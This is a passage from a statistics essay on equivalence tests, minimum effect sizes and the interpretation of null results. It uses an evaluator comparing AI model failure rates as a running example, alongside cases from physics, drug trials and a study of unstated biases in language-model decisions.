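$$(1.96 - 0.44) \times 2 = 3.04 \text{ points}$$

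A replication counts against the original study if its upper bound is below 3.04.

| Prompts per model in the replication | Observed difference (points) | Significantly different from zero? | Upper bound | Excludes 3.04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | no | 3.29 | no |
| 1,125 | 0 | no | 2.08 | yes |
| 1,125 | 1.5 | no | 3.58 | no |
| 7,200 | 1.5 | yes | 2.32 | yes |

A replication as small as the original is too noisy to count against it, even if it finds no difference. Simonsohn recommends about 2.5 times the original sample, here 1,125 prompts per model, which gives a 78% chance of excluding a difference of 3.04 points if the models are equally good. With 7,200 prompts and an observed difference of 1.5 points, the replication shows that the new model is worse, but also that the original study had little chance of detecting a difference this small and that its estimate of 5 points was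 far too high.

The rule is a good defence against inflated estimates, but it gives a strange result for very small studies. An original study with 50 prompts per model has a standard error of 6 points and a minimum of 9.1. Excluding a 9-point deterioration shows that the original study was nearly worthless as evidence, but reveals very little about whether the new model is worse. The 33% threshold is also a convention. A critic who had derived 2.8 points from a theory could ignore the rule altogether, since a replication with an upper bound of 2.9 would exclude 3.04 but not 2.8.

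### A failed prediction and an effect that still matters

Suppose the company will delay the new model's release if the model fails at least 1.5 points more often than the old one. This is the smallest effect that matters to the company, whatever the critic predicted. With 1,800 prompts per model and an observed difference of 1.0, the upper bound is 2.64, which excludes the critic's 2.8 but not the company's 1.5. The critic's prediction is therefore wrong, but the company still does not know whether to release the model.

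The reverse can happen too. With 7,200 prompts per model and an observed difference of 0.2, the upper bound is 1.02, and the company can go ahead. But someone whose theory implied a deterioration of at least half a point would have no reason to give up that theory.

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe a drug that failed partly because of this distinction. Two trials compared ximelagatran with warfarin, the standard drug for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Both excluded an increase of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events, the margin the researchers had set in advance. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that calculation but judged the margin "too generous". The agency, also worried about liver damage, refused approval.

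### Changing the minimum after seeing the data

After an observed difference of 1.0, the critic might say that the claim was "at least 1.5 points", which the data do not exclude. The critic could do the same after almost any study, since some positive number nearly always lies below the bound. A critic who keeps doing this has gone back to predicting "some effect", but still gets credit for a precise prediction.

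An evaluator can cheat in the other direction, by choosing a margin just above the upper bound. In simulations by Campbell and Gustafson, the rate of false equivalence claims stays at its nominal level when the margin is independent of the data, and rises as the correlation between them increases. They conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, and that writing it down beforehand is only one of the ways to guarantee this.

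Regulators have accepted a margin chosen after the trial. A trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza failed to show that it was better than an older drug, and the manufacturer had not specified a margin for showing that it was no worse. The regulators' statistician used the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3, below the margin, and the agency accepted the claim that Afrezza was no worse. The standard existed before the trial, so nobody had fitted it to the result. The European Medicines Agency still strongly discourages choosing a margin late, because it is hard to convince others that the data did not influence the choice.

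Michelson had to lower a prediction after seeing his data, and he did it properly. In his first ether experiment, in 1881, he overlooked the effect of the Earth's motion on the light travelling at right angles to that motion. A. Potier pointed out the mistake that winter, and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz later analysed it in detail. The correct prediction was half as large, less than a twentieth of a fringe, and barely greater than the experimental errors. Michelson had announced that the theory of a stationary ether was wrong, but he and Morley conceded that this conclusion "might well be questioned" and repeated the experiment with a light path about ten times as long.

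The mistake was in the geometry and would have been a mistake whatever fringe shift was observed, so it was legitimate to lower the prediction. The new experiment then tested the lower prediction. A critic who says "at least 1.5" after seeing the evaluator's results should likewise be able to point to an error that doesn't depend on those results, and should expect the evaluator to test the new figure on new prompts.

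Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a particular margin and should report the upper bound instead. If the harm from a decision grows with the size of the effect, anyone who has the bound can calculate a worst case that will hold 95% of the time. Earlier writers had objected that a claim based on the tightest margin the data allow may not replicate. If the evaluator observes 1.0 and announces that the difference is below 2.65, an identical second study has only about an even chance of supporting the same claim. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound should be judged by how useful it is to someone making a decision.

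They are right where nobody has made a prediction, and a reported bound of 2.64 is equally useful to the critic and the company, who can compare it with different numbers. But reporting a bound does not replace naming a number in advance, which allows a study to show that the critic was wrong. The ordinary bound also holds only for an error rate chosen beforehand. To let readers choose the rate afterwards, Koobs and Koning use e-values, measures of evidence against a claim that average at most 1 if the claim is true. With a simple e-value suited to the 5% level, the bound lies 2.45 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645, so an observed difference of 1.0 would no longer exclude 2.8.

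### From the number to the theory

The critic presumably has a reason for expecting a deterioration, such as a theory that a new training method makes models careless. To get from the theory to 2.8 points, the critic also has to assume that the company used the method, that the prompts give a careless model opportunities to fail, and that the scoring program detects failures. If any of these auxiliary assumptions is false, the prediction can be wrong even if the theory is true.

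A single faulty assumption can also raise the test's error rate far above its intended level. Suppose the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 12.8%, as the critic predicted, but the scoring program misses half of all failures. The measured rates will be about 5% and 6.4%, a difference of 1.4 points instead of 2.8. With 1,800 prompts per model, about 57% of studies would then wrongly exclude a 2.8-point difference, although the test is designed to do so only 5% of the time. Using more prompts would increase that 57%, because the estimates would cluster more tightly around 1.4 points.

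Psychologists argued over auxiliary assumptions after a famous 1983 finding failed to replicate. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had telephoned students on sunny and rainy days and found that those called on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives, unless the caller drew attention to the weather. The theory was that people consult their mood when they judge their lives, and mistake a mood caused by the weather for a sign of how life is going. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations later found that the effect of weather on life satisfaction was roughly zero.

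Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, lists three differences between the studies that might explain this, and uses data to check them:

- The original study used days on which the weather was likely to affect mood strongly, such as the first sunny days of spring, while the survey covered the whole year. But a US study of a million people looked specifically at unseasonable weather and found no larger effect.
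- The Australians had answered many other questions first, and may already have attributed their mood to something else. But the students had also been awake for hours and had made other judgements before the telephone rang.
- A national sample is more varied than a group of students, which could hide an effect. But life satisfaction varied slightly less in the survey (a standard deviation of 1.52 against 1.69).

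The original effect was also large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse was smaller, at about 1.5 points. Simonsohn concludes that the data overwhelmingly contradict an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction, but that the theory about mood may still be right. Schwarz had pointed out to him that the later studies did not measure mood. Other research suggests that the weather hardly changes mood, in which case the survey did not test the theory.

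How much blame the theory should take depends on how sure we were of it, and of the auxiliary assumptions, before the study. Suppose the predicted effect must appear if the theory and all the assumptions are true, and that a study will correctly exclude it if any of them is false. If we treat the theory and the assumptions as independent, Bayes' rule gives:

| Probability of the theory before | Probability that all assumptions hold before | Probability of the theory after the exclusion | Probability that all assumptions hold after the exclusion |
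|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 8% | 91% |

The same exclusion can leave a well-supported theory at 82% or at 8%, depending on how carefully the experimenters have checked everything else.

### The ether and gravitational waves

Morey, Homer and Proulx (2018), in *Beyond statistics*, compare two sets of null results that physicists treated very differently. Michelson and Morley mounted their apparatus on a stone slab floating in mercury and read the position of the fringes at 16 angles as it turned. They took readings over six turns at noon on three days and six turns in the evening on three days. The theory predicted a wave in the readings 0.4 fringe widths high. They found no such wave and judged that any shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the prediction (0.02) and probably less than a fortieth (0.01).

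The predicted shift grows with the square of the speed, so a twentieth of the shift corresponds to between a fifth and a quarter of the speed. The Earth was therefore moving through the ether at less than a quarter of its orbital speed, if at all. Michelson and Morley used the same reasoning as the exclusion test, though they did not run a significance test.

Michelson and Morley thought this was enough "entirely to refute" Augustin Fresnel's theory that the ether stays at rest while the Earth passes through it. It did not refute the ether itself, because George Stokes had proposed that the Earth carries the nearby ether along, which would produce no shift in a basement laboratory. They rejected Stokes's theory because Lorentz had found a contradiction in it, not because of their own data. They also thought it very unlikely that the solar system's motion had cancelled the Earth's at the time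 of the measurements, and planned to repeat the experiment every three months to rule this out.

The other case is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when massive objects such as black holes circle each other. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with a version of Michelson's apparatus whose arms are 4 km long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other. LIGO found nothing above the background noise in its first run, in 2002, and detected no waves in six more runs over more than a decade. The team published a series of upper limits and did not conclude that Einstein was wrong. In 2016 it announced that it had detected waves from two merging black holes.

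Morey and colleagues give three reasons why the LIGO team did not accept the null. More sensitive detectors were on the way, the existing ones were not sensitive enough to detect many of the events the team was looking for, and no rival theory was ready to replace general relativity. The second reason is sufficient on its own, because general relativity did not predict that LIGO would see anything in 2002, and the team had expected to see nothing. The team's upper limits excluded some rates of strong waves, but general relativity had not predicted rates that high.

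Michelson's 1881 experiment was in a similar position after Potier corrected the prediction. The 1881 and 1887 experiments tested the same theory and both gave null results, but the predicted shift was much larger than the measurement error only in 1887.

The lack of a rival theory would have mattered more if LIGO had become sensitive enough to make detections almost certain and had still found nothing. Physicists would then have had to choose between general relativity, which had passed a century of tests, and much less secure estimates of how often black holes merge. This case is close to the third row of the table, and physicists would mostly have blamed the estimates. Morey and colleagues think that a rival also helped to make the ether result convincing, since an older theory treated light as particles and needed no ether. A rival theory helps to explain why physicists eventually abandoned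 the ether, which relativity made redundant in 1905. But the exclusion of 0.4 fringe widths did not depend on having a theory to replace the ether.

### Positive controls

Experimenters can test some auxiliary assumptions directly by using a positive control, which means including an effect they know exists and checking that the study detects it. In a trial comparing a new drug with an established one, a placebo group makes this check possible. Suppose patients on the two drugs do equally well. The drugs may be equally good, or a difference may have been hidden because patients recovered without help, stopped taking their pills or received other medicines. If the placebo group does worse than the group on the established drug, by about as much as in earlier trials, these other explanations become much less plausible.

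The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. A trial without it is more likely to wrongly find two drugs equivalent, but no more likely to wrongly find one better. The agency considers a trial with three groups (the new drug, the established drug and a placebo) scientifically ideal, though it is often unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective drug exists. Without a placebo group, researchers must compare the patients, the missing data and the results for the established drug with those of earlier trials. This is weaker evidence of assay sensitivity, because the trials may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

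The evaluator has no such ethical difficulty, and could give the scoring program 200 answers that people have already marked as failures. If the program missed half of them, the evaluator would have found the fault that made a 2.8-point difference look like 1.4. To check the whole procedure, the evaluator could alter the old model so that it fails 2.8 points more often, then test it the same way as the new one. Similar checks can show whether testers have got an AI system to show what it can do.

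A positive control supports only the assumptions that the known effect shares with the predicted one. While setting up their apparatus, Michelson and Morley turned a screw that changed the length of one light path, and watched the fringes respond. This showed that the instrument reacted to small differences between the paths, but not that the ether flowed freely through the laboratory walls. They suggested that someone might try again on a mountain top, with a glass cover or none.

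The size of the known effect matters too. If the evaluator's altered model fails 20 points more often than the original, almost any study will detect the difference, even one with 100 prompts per model, which would usually miss a difference of 2.8 points.

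## What separate null results leave open when there are many small effects

So far the critic's prediction has concerned a single comparison. But a company may change many things about a model in a year, including its training data, its instructions and its safety filters. Suppose it makes twenty changes, and each raises the failure rate by half a percentage point. The evaluator tests each one separately, comparing the old model with a copy that has only that change, on 1,800 fresh prompts for each side. Every comparison has a standard error of 1 point, so each test has only about 8% power to detect its half-point effect. The chance that all twenty are non-significant is

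$$(1 - 0.079)^{20} \approx 0.19$$

The evaluator would therefore find nothing wrong with any of the changes about one time in five. But if the effects of the changes add up, the failure rate has doubled from 10% to 20%.

Adding up the twenty estimates gives a better test. Twenty effects of 0.5 points total 10 points, and the standard error of the sum is only √20 × 1, or about 4.5 points, because some of the chance errors cancel. The expected total is therefore 2.24 standard errors from zero, and a test of the sum has about 61% power.

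The same applies to upper bounds. The average upper bound for a single change is 0.5 + 1.645, or about 2.1 points, and twenty of these add up to about 43. The upper bound on the sum averages 10 + 1.645 × 4.47, or about 17. Someone who wants an upper bound on the total should calculate it from the sum of the estimates, since adding the separate bounds assumes that every estimate was too low at once.

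Bigger samples for the separate tests do not solve the problem. With 7,200 prompts per model, there is about a 97% chance that all twenty tests would exclude the critic's 2.8 points. Each exclusion would be correct, but the total effect would still be 10 points.

The most efficient solution is to test the old model against one that has all twenty changes. With 1,800 prompts per model, or 3,600 in total, a difference of 10 points is more than eight standard errors from zero, so the evaluator would almost certainly detect it. The separate tests use 72,000 prompts and miss the deterioration 39% of the time, even when the evaluator sums their results. They are useful mainly for finding out which changes to undo.

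### Pooled and hierarchical estimates

When nobody can test the combination, for example because the twenty results come from different teams, the evaluator can pool the results by averaging them. The average here has a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22 points. Testing the average is the same as testing the sum with everything divided by twenty, so it also has 61% power.

An average does not show how much the changes differ from one another. A hierarchical estimate treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and uses the data to estimate its mean m and standard deviation τ. It then pulls each observed difference D towards the mean:

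$$\text{revised estimate} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,(D - m)$$

This combines an estimate with a prior, as the earlier Bayesian calculation did, except that the prior comes from the other changes. Suppose the twenty estimates average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of 1, which leaves a variance of 1.5² − 1² = 1.25 for real differences between the changes. An estimate of 1.9 then shrinks to about 1.3. If the estimates had a standard deviation of only 1, there would be no sign of real differences, and every revised estimate would be 0.5.

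The revised estimates still add up to 10 points because the method pulls them towards their own average. A sceptic might instead pull each one towards zero, which could remove most of the total. For example, a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point is reasonable for a single minor change, but it cuts each estimate to a fifth of its size and the sum from 10 points to 2.

Both methods depend on the errors being independent. Suppose the evaluator saves money by testing the old model once and comparing all twenty copies with the same 1,800 results. If the old model happened to do unusually well on those prompts, all twenty changes will look harmful. Any two of the comparisons now have errors with a correlation of 0.5, and the errors no longer cancel:

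| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the sum (points) | Power to detect a total of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 11% |

When all the changes are measured against the same baseline, testing their sum is hardly better than testing one change. Even an easily overlooked correlation of 0.1 between their errors removes more than half of the power. In a hierarchical model that ignores the correlation, the shared error will also look like a real effect common to all the changes.

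The other assumption is that the effects add. If all twenty changes break the same half per cent of prompts, the finished model is only half a point worse. The combined effect can also be much larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, suppose a model writes harmful answers to 10% of prompts and has two filters, each of which independently misses a tenth of the harmful answers. With both filters, 0.1% of prompts get a harmful answer. Removing either filter raises this to 1%, an increase of 0.9 points, so adding the two effects predicts an increase of 1.8 points. Removing both raises the rate to 10%, an increase of 9.9 points.

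Psychologists have argued about the same assumption. Some hold that small effects deserve attention because they can grow over time or across a large population. *Not all effects are indispensable* objects that this argument covers only the mechanism that makes an effect larger, when others in the same setting may counteract it. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the total is small. Without a test of the twenty effects combined, it is as much a guess that they cancel out as that they add up to 10 points.

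### Many predictions and many exclusions

Suppose the critic predicted that each of the twenty changes adds 2.8 points, and is right about all of them. At 80% power, about four of the twenty tests will still be non-significant, and there is only a 1% chance that none will be. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to pick out one of those four and say it refutes the critic. If all twenty effects are exactly the predicted size, eight or more non-significant results will occur about 3% of the time, so it would take at least eight to reject the whole set of predictions at the 5% level.

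The evaluator may instead want to claim that all twenty effects are below 2.8 points. If this claim requires all twenty tests to exclude 2.8, each test can use the ordinary 5% level, because the result must pass every test, including the test of any change that really adds 2.8 points or more. The two one-sided tests for equivalence need no correction for the same reason.

With 1,800 prompts per model, a harmless change has an 88% chance of passing its test, so twenty harmless changes all pass only about 7% of the time. For all twenty to have an 80% chance of passing, each would need a 98.9% chance, which takes about 3,550 prompts per model. A single change needs about 1,420 for an 80% chance of passing.

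An evaluator who wants to report twelve exclusions out of twenty as changes shown to be safe needs to correct for the number of tests. If all twenty changes really added 2.8 points, there would be a 64% chance that at least one test wrongly excluded that figure. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each exclusion must then hold at the 0.25% level, which puts the cutoff 2.81 standard errors below 2.8, or almost at zero. A change would count as safe only if the changed model failed no more often in the sample than the old one.

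*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) makes a claim about an AI detector that holds only if every test passes. It compares its margin and confidence level with those of medical trials, including CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. CAP-IT allowed a loss of 8 percentage points, and its 90% interval ran from −3.8 to 3.9. The comparison shows that the procedure is respectable, but the loss doctors would accept in return for using less antibiotic is no guide to what a detector's users should accept. A margin also limits only the comparison it applies to, so two groups of people whose error rates are each within 8 points of the average can be 16 points apart.

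### Drift across versions

Small losses can also add up across versions. Suppose the company releases ten new versions, each 1 point worse than the one before. The evaluator compares each version with its predecessor, using 7,200 prompts per model, and approves it if the test excludes a deterioration of 2.8 points. The first new version has a 97% chance of approval. The estimates get noisier as failures become more common, so the chance falls, but it is still 86% for the tenth. After ten approvals the failure rate has risen from 10% to 20%, and the rule sets no limit on the total increase.

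Medical researchers call this biocreep. A slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which the next generation of trials tests new treatments (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*). Regulators typically want a margin that preserves at least half of the established drug's effect. If each new drug preserves half of its predecessor's effect, the third new drug has an eighth of the original's. Trials of coronary stents and implantable heart valves often set margins as a ratio of risks. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that many allowed ratios above 1.5 without a clear benefit to offset the added risk. Three successive 1.5-fold increases would multiply the risk by about 3.4.

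When patients don't keep to their assigned treatment, the two groups become more alike, which makes approval even easier. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring an inferior treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The article describes a chain of four treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, each tested only against the one before.

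These calculations show what the rules permit, but medicine may not have declined in the way they allow. Beryl and Vach tried to find out whether it had by collecting registered non-inferiority trials from a seven-year period and estimating the distribution of their true effects. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, a study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins do not prevent a loss of effectiveness on average. It also suggests a motive for setting the margins too wide, since narrow ones require huge, expensive trials. But a conclusion about the average trial doesn't establish that any particular line of treatments has got steadily worse.

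The remedy is to keep the reference fixed. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the comparison drug. Researchers looking for the shortest effective course of treatment have the same problem if they test 12 weeks against 14, then 10 against 12, and so on. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (2020) instead tests many durations in one trial, fits a curve to their cure rates and compares every point on it with the longest duration. In its worked example, a shorter course's cure rate may be at most 10 percentage points below that of the longest course.

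For the evaluator, a fixed reference means comparing each version with the first model. With 7,200 prompts per model and a true loss of 1 point per version, the two rules give very different results:

| Version | True increase over the first model (points) | Chance of approval against the previous version | Chance of approval against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 2 | 96% | 46% |
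| 3 | 3 | 95% | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 86% | under 0.1% |

This takes the company little extra work. If the evaluator tested each version once and used that result to compare it with both the version before and the version after, adding the differences gives the last failure rate minus the first. The chance errors of the versions in between cancel, so the standard error of the total is about the same as for a single comparison. The subtraction works only if the prompts and the scoring stayed the same, and companies revise both. An evaluator who expects revisions should keep the first model available and run it again on the new prompts.

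### Averages that hide large effects

A single comparison can also miss a large effect because it is averaged with smaller ones. Suppose the new model fails 10 points more often on questions about drug doses, which make up 5% of the prompts, and is as good as the old one on everything else. The overall increase is half a point, so the evaluator's test has the same 8% power as before. Testing the dose questions alone helps only somewhat, because there are only about 90 of them among the 1,800 prompts. The standard error for that group is about 5.3 points, so the test detects the 10-point increase less than half the time. With 1,800 dose questions per model, the test would almost certainly detect it.

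An upper bound on an average effect therefore only weakly limits the effect on a small subset of prompts. For example, an overall estimate of 1.0 points has an upper bound of 2.64. If the whole deterioration fell on 5% of the prompts, that bound would allow an increase of 2.64/0.05, or about 53 points, on those prompts. The limit is weakest for failures that are rare but catastrophic.

Effects in opposite directions are harder to notice because they can average exactly zero. If half of the prompts are in English, and the new model fails 5 points less often on those and 5 points more often on prompts in other languages, a larger sample only makes the evaluator more confident of "no difference". A test that compares the two groups would easily find the 10-point gap, since its standard error with the original 1,800 prompts is only 2 points.

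The evaluator first has to think of checking language, though. If both models answer the same prompts, the number of prompts on which only one fails can be a warning sign. Two models that each fail 10% of the time might fail on the same prompts or on entirely different ones. Some disagreement is random, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the old model twice shows how much random disagreement to expect, and much more than that suggests the new model has become better at some things and worse at others.

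To claim that no group of prompts has got worse by 2.8 points, the evaluator must rule out a drop that large in every group. For an 80% chance of doing so across twenty groups, each model needs 3,550 prompts per group, the same number as before, or 71,000 in total. The claim would cover only those twenty groups.

### When nearly everything has a small effect

Some psychologists think effects are hardly ever exactly zero. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) lists ten influences that distort tests of weak theories. Meehl thought they were usually sizeable and pulled in different directions, and that nobody knew how large they were. One was the "crud factor", the tendency of everything in behavioural research to correlate at least slightly with everything else. A large enough study will then find a significant effect whether or not the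 theory that predicted it is true.

Brent Wilson, Christine Harris and John Wixted concluded from this in 2022 that researchers testing a theory can collect too much data, according to the Psychonomic Society's summary, *The Goldilocks zone of sample size*. Very large samples detect small effects that arise for reasons unrelated to the theory but happen to point in the predicted direction. Wilson and his colleagues call these theoretical false positives, since the effect is real but the theory is wrong. They recommend a sample that is neither too small nor too large for testing a theory, and as much data as possible for only measuring an effect.

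Suppose any retraining moves a model's failure rate by 0.3 points, up or down. The test would detect this change 6% of the time with 1,800 prompts per model and 85% of the time with 180,000. With the larger sample, a critic who had predicted only that the new model would be worse would have about a 43% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, even if the theory behind the prediction were nonsense.

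A smaller sample protects against this error only by making the study too insensitive to detect the nuisance effect. Predicting a minimum effect protects against it without discarding data. If the critic predicts at least 2.8 points and the evaluator observes 0.3 with 180,000 prompts per model, the upper bound is 0.46, and the prediction clearly fails. More data always help when testing a stated minimum. *Estimating the False Positive Risk in Psychological Science* (2021) reaches a similar view because an effect has a low prior probability of being exactly zero, and it urges psychologists to test hypotheses that specify a minimum effect size.

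For the prediction to support the theory, the minimum must be well above what irrelevant causes produce, so someone has to measure that amount. Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, complain that researchers often invoke the crud factor to dismiss tiny significant effects without understanding what it is. The evaluator can measure it more easily than most psychologists can. The company could retrain the old model several times, changing only the random starting point, and the evaluator could see how much the copies' failure rates vary. If a critic predicts a deterioration no larger than that variation, the prediction can't support the theory even if it comes true.

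An effect too small to support a theory can still matter to the company. Twenty half-point effects can double the failure rate whether or not they have an interesting explanation. But the company needs evidence that they do. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that anyone who claims a small effect has important consequences must supply evidence and reasoning that could turn out to be wrong. They add that "small" has no meaning outside a particular context. The company would get its evidence by testing the model with all twenty changes.

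### Hidden biases that a search did not flag

Many small effects plausibly matter when language models judge applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for features of an application that change a model's decision but that the model does not mention in its written reasoning. One language model proposes features, such as the applicant's gender or a formal tone, and another writes two versions of each application that differ only in one proposed feature. Among the pairs that received different decisions, a significance test then checks whether one version got the favorable decision more often than the other.

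The search covered seven models making decisions on job interviews, loans and university places. It flagged 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved 6 points more loan applications when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. (Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.)

Most of the features that the search did not flag are not null results. In 83% of the cases without a reported effect, the search discarded the feature because the model openly mentioned it. The remaining 17% include both features that failed to reach significance and features that nobody tested on that model.

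The true null results are weak evidence, because the search tested between 30 and 190 features per model and used Bonferroni's correction to avoid false positives. This set the significance level for each feature at roughly 0.1%. With 1,600 pairs of applications, the chance of detecting a bias depends on its size and on how many pairs receive different decisions, which ranged from 5% to 20%:

| True bias (points) | Power if 20% of pairs get different decisions | Power if 10% do |
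|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 22% |
| 3.4 | 40% | 84% |
| 5 | 88% | over 99% |

In the less favourable column, a bias of the average flagged size would go undetected more than half the time. A non-significant result alone would exclude, at the 5% level, only biases of about 5.5 points or more. Many features were tested on fewer pairs than that, because the search dropped a feature early if it seemed to have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. With 400 pairs, the standard error can be as high as 2.2 points. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on one model, it flagged gender every time but minority ethnicity only twice. Someone who had seen only one of the other three runs might have concluded that the model ignored ethnicity.

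Arcuschin and colleagues say that their effect sizes "should be read as lower bounds", since the strict tests suppress borderline cases. The number of biases they found is a lower bound, but the estimated sizes probably aren't, because significant estimates tend to be exaggerated, and a stricter test makes the exaggeration worse. Among the features that the search dropped early, chance made some estimates too small.

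A further experiment gives direct evidence about the unflagged features. Arcuschin and colleagues took nine features from the job task and ran each on all of the roughly 1,336 applications, without dropping any early. They did this three times, with freshly written pairs each time, and used one model, Gemma 3 12B. The search had flagged four of the features in other models and had not flagged the other five:

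| Feature added to the application | Previously flagged? | Average effect over three runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | yes | 2.2 |
| Female applicant (gender) | yes | 1.4 |
| Female applicant (gender identity) | yes | 1.4 |
| Spanish language ability | yes | 1.6 |
| Microsoft Office skills | no | 1.8 |
| Professional email address | no | 2.0 |
| Willingness to relocate | no | 2.8 |
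| Skill in operating equipment | no | 2.3 |
| Higher education level | no | 1.4 |

The unflagged features had slightly larger effects on average (2.0 points) than the flagged ones (1.6). Arcuschin and colleagues ran the experiment to see whether rewriting the pairs changes the results. It hardly does, and all 27 estimates are positive. The experiment also illustrates how pooling can detect effects that separate tests miss. Even if 20% of pairs received different decisions, each feature's standard error would be about 1.2 points. The standard error for the average of the five unflagged features would be 0.55 points if their errors were independent, and their average effect is nearly four times as large.

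These five effects may not be hidden biases. An employer may reasonably prefer someone who is better educated or willing to move, and Arcuschin and colleagues switched off the check for whether the model mentioned the feature, so this experiment doesn't show whether the effects were hidden. The five estimates may also share an error. If the language model that writes the pairs tends to make the version with the feature slightly more polished, every feature will seem to help, and pooling the results will make that mistake look more certain. Polish cannot explain every effect in the study, because adding the feature "male" lowered an applicant's chances. But it could explain an effect of a point or two, which makes it a good candidate for the background level that a predicted minimum should exceed.

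A smaller experiment tested whether the preference for Spanish speakers was a preference for languages in general. It used Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four models, with 200 pairs each, and none of the languages passed the full search. Yet the estimates for Spanish were 5.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 4.5 points. Their average of 4.4 is almost four standard errors from zero if the errors are independent, although any peculiarities of those 200 applications may have affected all four models. The average for German was −0.1. The four null results alone would not have shown this difference between Spanish and German.

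How much the non-significant features matter to an applicant depends on how their effects combine. QwQ-32B had 37 such features in the job task. If each were worth 1 point and the effects added, an applicant with all the favoured versions would have a 37-point advantage over one with none. Few people are at either extreme. If each applicant had an independent 50% probability of having each favoured version, the standard deviation of applicants' chances of success would be only about 3 points. The true spread could be smaller, because some features overlap, or larger, because favoured features tend to occur together in the same people. Arcuschin and colleagues varied one feature at a time, so their data don't show which is true. A direct test would compare the model's decisions on applications with many favoured features and applications with none.

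## Claims of no difference on AI benchmarks

Developers often release a compressed or updated language model and claim that it performs as well as the original. Their evidence is usually two benchmark scores a fraction of a point apart. The strength of this evidence depends on the standard error of the gap. The evaluator has so far calculated the standard error from separate prompts for each model, but the calculation changes on a benchmark because both models answer the same questions.

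Card, Henderson and colleagues found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that underpowered experiments were common in language research. On several tasks in GLUE, a popular benchmark, the test sets were too small to give adequate power for most comparisons with the best existing models. A typical machine-translation test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one point on BLEU, the usual translation score. Miller's 2024 guide set out the standard errors that researchers should report for language-model tests, including those for paired and grouped questions.

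### Both models answer the same prompts

Suppose the evaluator gives both models the same 1,800 prompts. As before, the old model fails on 171 and the new one on 189, so the observed difference D is 1.0 point. Both models fail on 135 of the prompts, the new model alone fails on 54, and the old model alone fails on 36.

The evaluator scores each prompt +1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the old one fails, and 0 if they do equally well. The average of these scores is (54 − 36)/1,800, or 1.0 point. Its standard error depends on the share of prompts on which the models disagree, here called p_d, which is 90/1,800, or 5%:

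$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - D^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 - 0.0001}{1800}} \approx 0.0053$$

That is 0.53 points, about half the standard error for separate prompts. Two models that each failed independently on 10% of prompts would disagree on 18% of them. These two disagree much less often, so chance tends to produce a smaller gap between them.

The difference is now 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is still not significant (p = 0.06). The upper bound of 1.87 points easily excludes the critic's 2.8 points, but not the 1.5 points at which the company would delay the release.

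### Related prompts and repeated answers

This calculation treats the 1,800 prompts as independent. Suppose instead that they come from 180 passages of text, with ten questions about each. A model that misreads a passage may then get several questions wrong at once. To allow for this, the evaluator adds up the scores within each passage before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{passages}} \Big(\sum_{\text{prompts in passage}} (d_i - D)\Big)^2}$$

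with d_i for the score on each prompt. Say the disagreements come in threes: the new model alone fails three questions on each of 18 passages, and the old model alone fails three on each of 12 others. Three independent disagreements would add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the sum of squares. Three in the same direction on one passage add 3² = 9. The sum is therefore about 270 instead of 90, and the standard error rises to 0.91 points.

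| How the evaluator collects the data | Standard error (points) | Upper bound (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Power at 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | 1.00 | 2.64 | 2.8 | 32% |
| Same prompts, all independent | 0.53 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 81% |
| Same prompts, disagreements in threes | 0.91 | 2.50 | 2.6 | 38% |

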